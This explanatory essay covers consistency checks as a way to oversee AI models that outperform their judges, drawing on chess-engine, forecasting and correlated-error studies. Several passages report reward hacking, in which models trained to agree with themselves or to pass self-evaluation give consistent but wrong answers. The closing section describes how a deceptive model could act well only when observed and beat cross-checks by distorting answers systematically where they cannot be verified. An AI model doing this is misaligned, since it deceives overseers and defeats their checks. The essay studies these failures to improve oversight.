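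Larger models can even look less consistent. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 14 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text. If such a model treats "dog" as a plausible way to complete "A Golden Retriever is a", it should treat "mammal" as plausible too. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model met this kind of requirement better than chance in 79.7% of cases, while the largest one they tested did so in 45.2%. Larger models also did worse on one of the other four tests, the one involving chains of such facts. But these scores come from the probabilities of single words, and a larger model may have learned that people are more likely to write "dog" there than "mammal". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

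## What agreement and disagreement tell an overseer

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If the forecaster says 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. An overseer can see this without knowing anything about football or waiting for the results, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which number is wrong, or whether both are.

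*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general method for checking models that are better at a task than the people judging them. The overseer needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers. Whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* must hold for the true answers, even if nobody knows what those are. If the model's answers break *Q*, they can't all be true. Answers that satisfy *Q* may still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who says 50% for the trophy and 60% for the group stage has obeyed the rule, but both numbers may be badly off.

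### Checks on chess engines and forecasters

In 2023 machines clearly outperformed people at few tasks outside games, so Fluri and colleagues began with chess. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Few people could say whether a score is right, but even a novice knows that some positions must have equal scores. For example, if a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning it by 90 degrees doesn't change who should win.

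Fluri and colleagues turned or reflected 200,000 such positions. Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The rare failures could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance, because the move let White go for checkmate.

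They then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which bred new positions from the ones that had produced the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling, though fewer small ones. An overseer who picks questions at random can therefore measure a reassuringly low failure rate in a model that still fails badly on questions found by a targeted search.

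Forecasting is closer to the overseer's real problem, because the ground truth does not exist yet. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but Fluri and colleagues found that the total was off by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of questions. When they prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

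Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. One of their measures of inconsistency was the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both at those odds and make money whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

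How well consistency predicted accuracy depended heavily on the check. One of the best checks required the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. Forecasters that broke this rule less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. A simpler check required the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that followed the rule more closely tended to be less accurate. Some of the positive correlations may exist only because better models do better at everything.

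### When a cross-check is worth doing

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of those ten checks while knowing nothing. Its forecasts would be as consistent on those seven as good forecasts, so the overseer learns nothing from their consistency. A cross-check is useful only if wrong answers lead to disagreement more often than right answers do.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer flags every answer that disagrees with its cross-check. Right answers can be flagged too, because the cross-check may be wrong.

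| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate among flagged answers | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| 40% | 40% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| 20% | 40% | 4 of 36 (11%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |

When disagreement flags 90% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, the overseer can accept the unflagged half with some confidence and spend any remaining effort checking the flagged half, although most of those answers are right too. When both rates are 40%, disagreement doesn't help the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones. When wrong answers cause less disagreement than right ones, agreement is evidence that an answer is wrong.

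The best models in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic test contradicted themselves roughly half the time. Cross-checking such a model could still be useful, since it flags half the answers in the most favourable case above. Its usefulness depends on the gap between the two rates, which an overseer can measure only on questions with known answers.

A model's near-unanimous answers can be barely more accurate than its answers overall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. On that set, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of its runs. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% of all its runs. Agreement was more useful with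 the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Its most common answer was wrong 28% of the time when at least 40 samples agreed, compared with 42% overall.

Ding measured agreement between repeated samples rather than between related questions, but the result shows how a cross-check can stop working as a model's answers become more uniform. If a model nearly always agrees with itself, whether it is right or wrong, an overseer can't use that agreement to tell which answers are correct.

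### Models that are consistently wrong

Rephrasing does not catch every error either. *FirmCORe* (2026), a set of questions about which companies might work together, includes each question in two languages. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models each gave the same wrong answer in both languages on 21.5% to 26.2% of the questions. An overseer who checked only whether the two answers matched would have accepted these errors.

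In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found signs that more consistent models may be more worrying. They tested 10 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts ranging from Bayes' rule to heart attacks. Each model produced something meant to have a certain property, then judged in a separate prompt whether it did. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" would be the right answer, then answered it.

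Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the results with a collection of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on clinical cases. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for how well each model did on medical exam questions. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not help predict whether the model would make mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

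The evidence is suggestive at best. The study is observational and covers only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the link. The link also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it. A model that tends to say yes would also pass many of the tests, and the researchers could not fully separate that tendency from real consistency.

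Still, the result seems to contradict Bottman and colleagues, who found that models whose direct and step-by-step answers agreed more often were also more accurate. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Bottman and colleagues compared two routes to the same answer, where a mistake on one route will often make the answers differ. Mancoridis and Hitzig had a model judge its own work, where one misconception can cause errors in both. They also counted known mistakes rather than measuring overall accuracy. A doctor who learned an outdated dose for one drug will prescribe it every time and approve it whenever she reviews her notes, yet she may treat more patients correctly than a colleague who keeps changing his mind.

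The two studies also apply to different decisions. An overseer choosing a model should not assume that the most consistent one is the safest, but once a model is chosen, agreement may still help the overseer decide which of its answers to accept.

### Asking a different model

A second doctor who trained elsewhere might notice the outdated dose. Similarly, a second model can catch the first one's consistent errors, as long as it doesn't make the same ones.

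Two studies from 2025 found that models often make the same mistakes. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

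*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond what accuracy would produce. This excess agreement rose with capability among 130 models. The researchers also had models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

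An example with invented numbers shows why shared errors matter. Suppose two models each answer 20% of a set of four-option questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on 65% of the questions, and 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, and they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They agree on 79% of the questions, and 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A second opinion still helps, since either model alone is wrong 20% of the time, but the overseer sees more agreement and has less reason to trust it.

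Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of evidence as *n* real ones:

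*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of independent judgements is *n* when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. For the three leading models it is 1.4. For ten judgements from smaller open models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, it was about 3.5.

Adding weaker models to the panel made its errors more varied but did not always improve its verdicts. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A majority can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but an overseer without the answer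 key could not have known which model was right.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of this. If the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will seem to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Ding noticed that a minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they tested the smaller models, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels matter less.

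### Training a model to agree with itself

If inconsistency is a fault, developers could try to train models to avoid it. In *Position*, Itamar Pres and colleagues propose scoring a model on several related answers at once. For example, a model that agreed with two users who held opposite views would get a low score. The researchers argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than writing consistent answers, and often requires no ground truth.

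They concede that a model could satisfy such a rule in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they propose also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or keeping the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Experiments with related kinds of training have shown this danger. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed just as the reward rose sharply, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model trained on 64 ten-option questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, which made it easy for its answers to agree.

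Training can also make a cross-check less informative without such an obvious collapse. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a cross-check flags 90% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Training then cuts those rates to 10% and 5% without correcting any answers. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong rises from 4% to 19%, even though the overseer sees disagreement fall from 50% of cases to 6%. Disagreement would also have fallen if training had corrected the wrong answers, so the overseer can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether training corrected answers or only made the check flag fewer of them.

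A little ground truth can help when a model evaluates its own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve as the evaluator, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems prevented this.

An overseer can also keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent on certain checks. The forecasts did better on those checks, but did not reliably improve on others or in accuracy. This suggests that the unused checks would still have shown how limited the improvement was. Pres and colleagues hope that broader training will generalise to new kinds of consistency. That would help the overseer if it came from greater accuracy, but if the training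 makes a model's answers consistent regardless of whether they are true, the unused checks will become less informative too.

### A model that keeps its story straight

The wrong answers discussed so far have been honest mistakes, but a model might also mislead its overseer on purpose and take care not to contradict itself. In an appendix to *Position*, Pres and colleagues suggest that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it notice when someone is overseeing it and behave well only then. They reply that lies become harder to sustain as more answers have to fit together, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report its intentions. Fluri and colleagues also assume that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Neither paper tested these arguments on a deceptive model.

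Checking answers against one another works best against a liar who improvises. A roofer who invents each price separately will soon contradict himself, but one who adds 30% to every honest price will quote parts that add up to his total. A model that knew the right answers could similarly distort each one according to a fixed rule.

The homeowner can look up the price of tiles and discover the roofer's 30%. He can avoid this by quoting honestly for the tiles and hiding the whole overcharge in the labour, which she can't price. His figures will still add up, and the one she can check will be correct.
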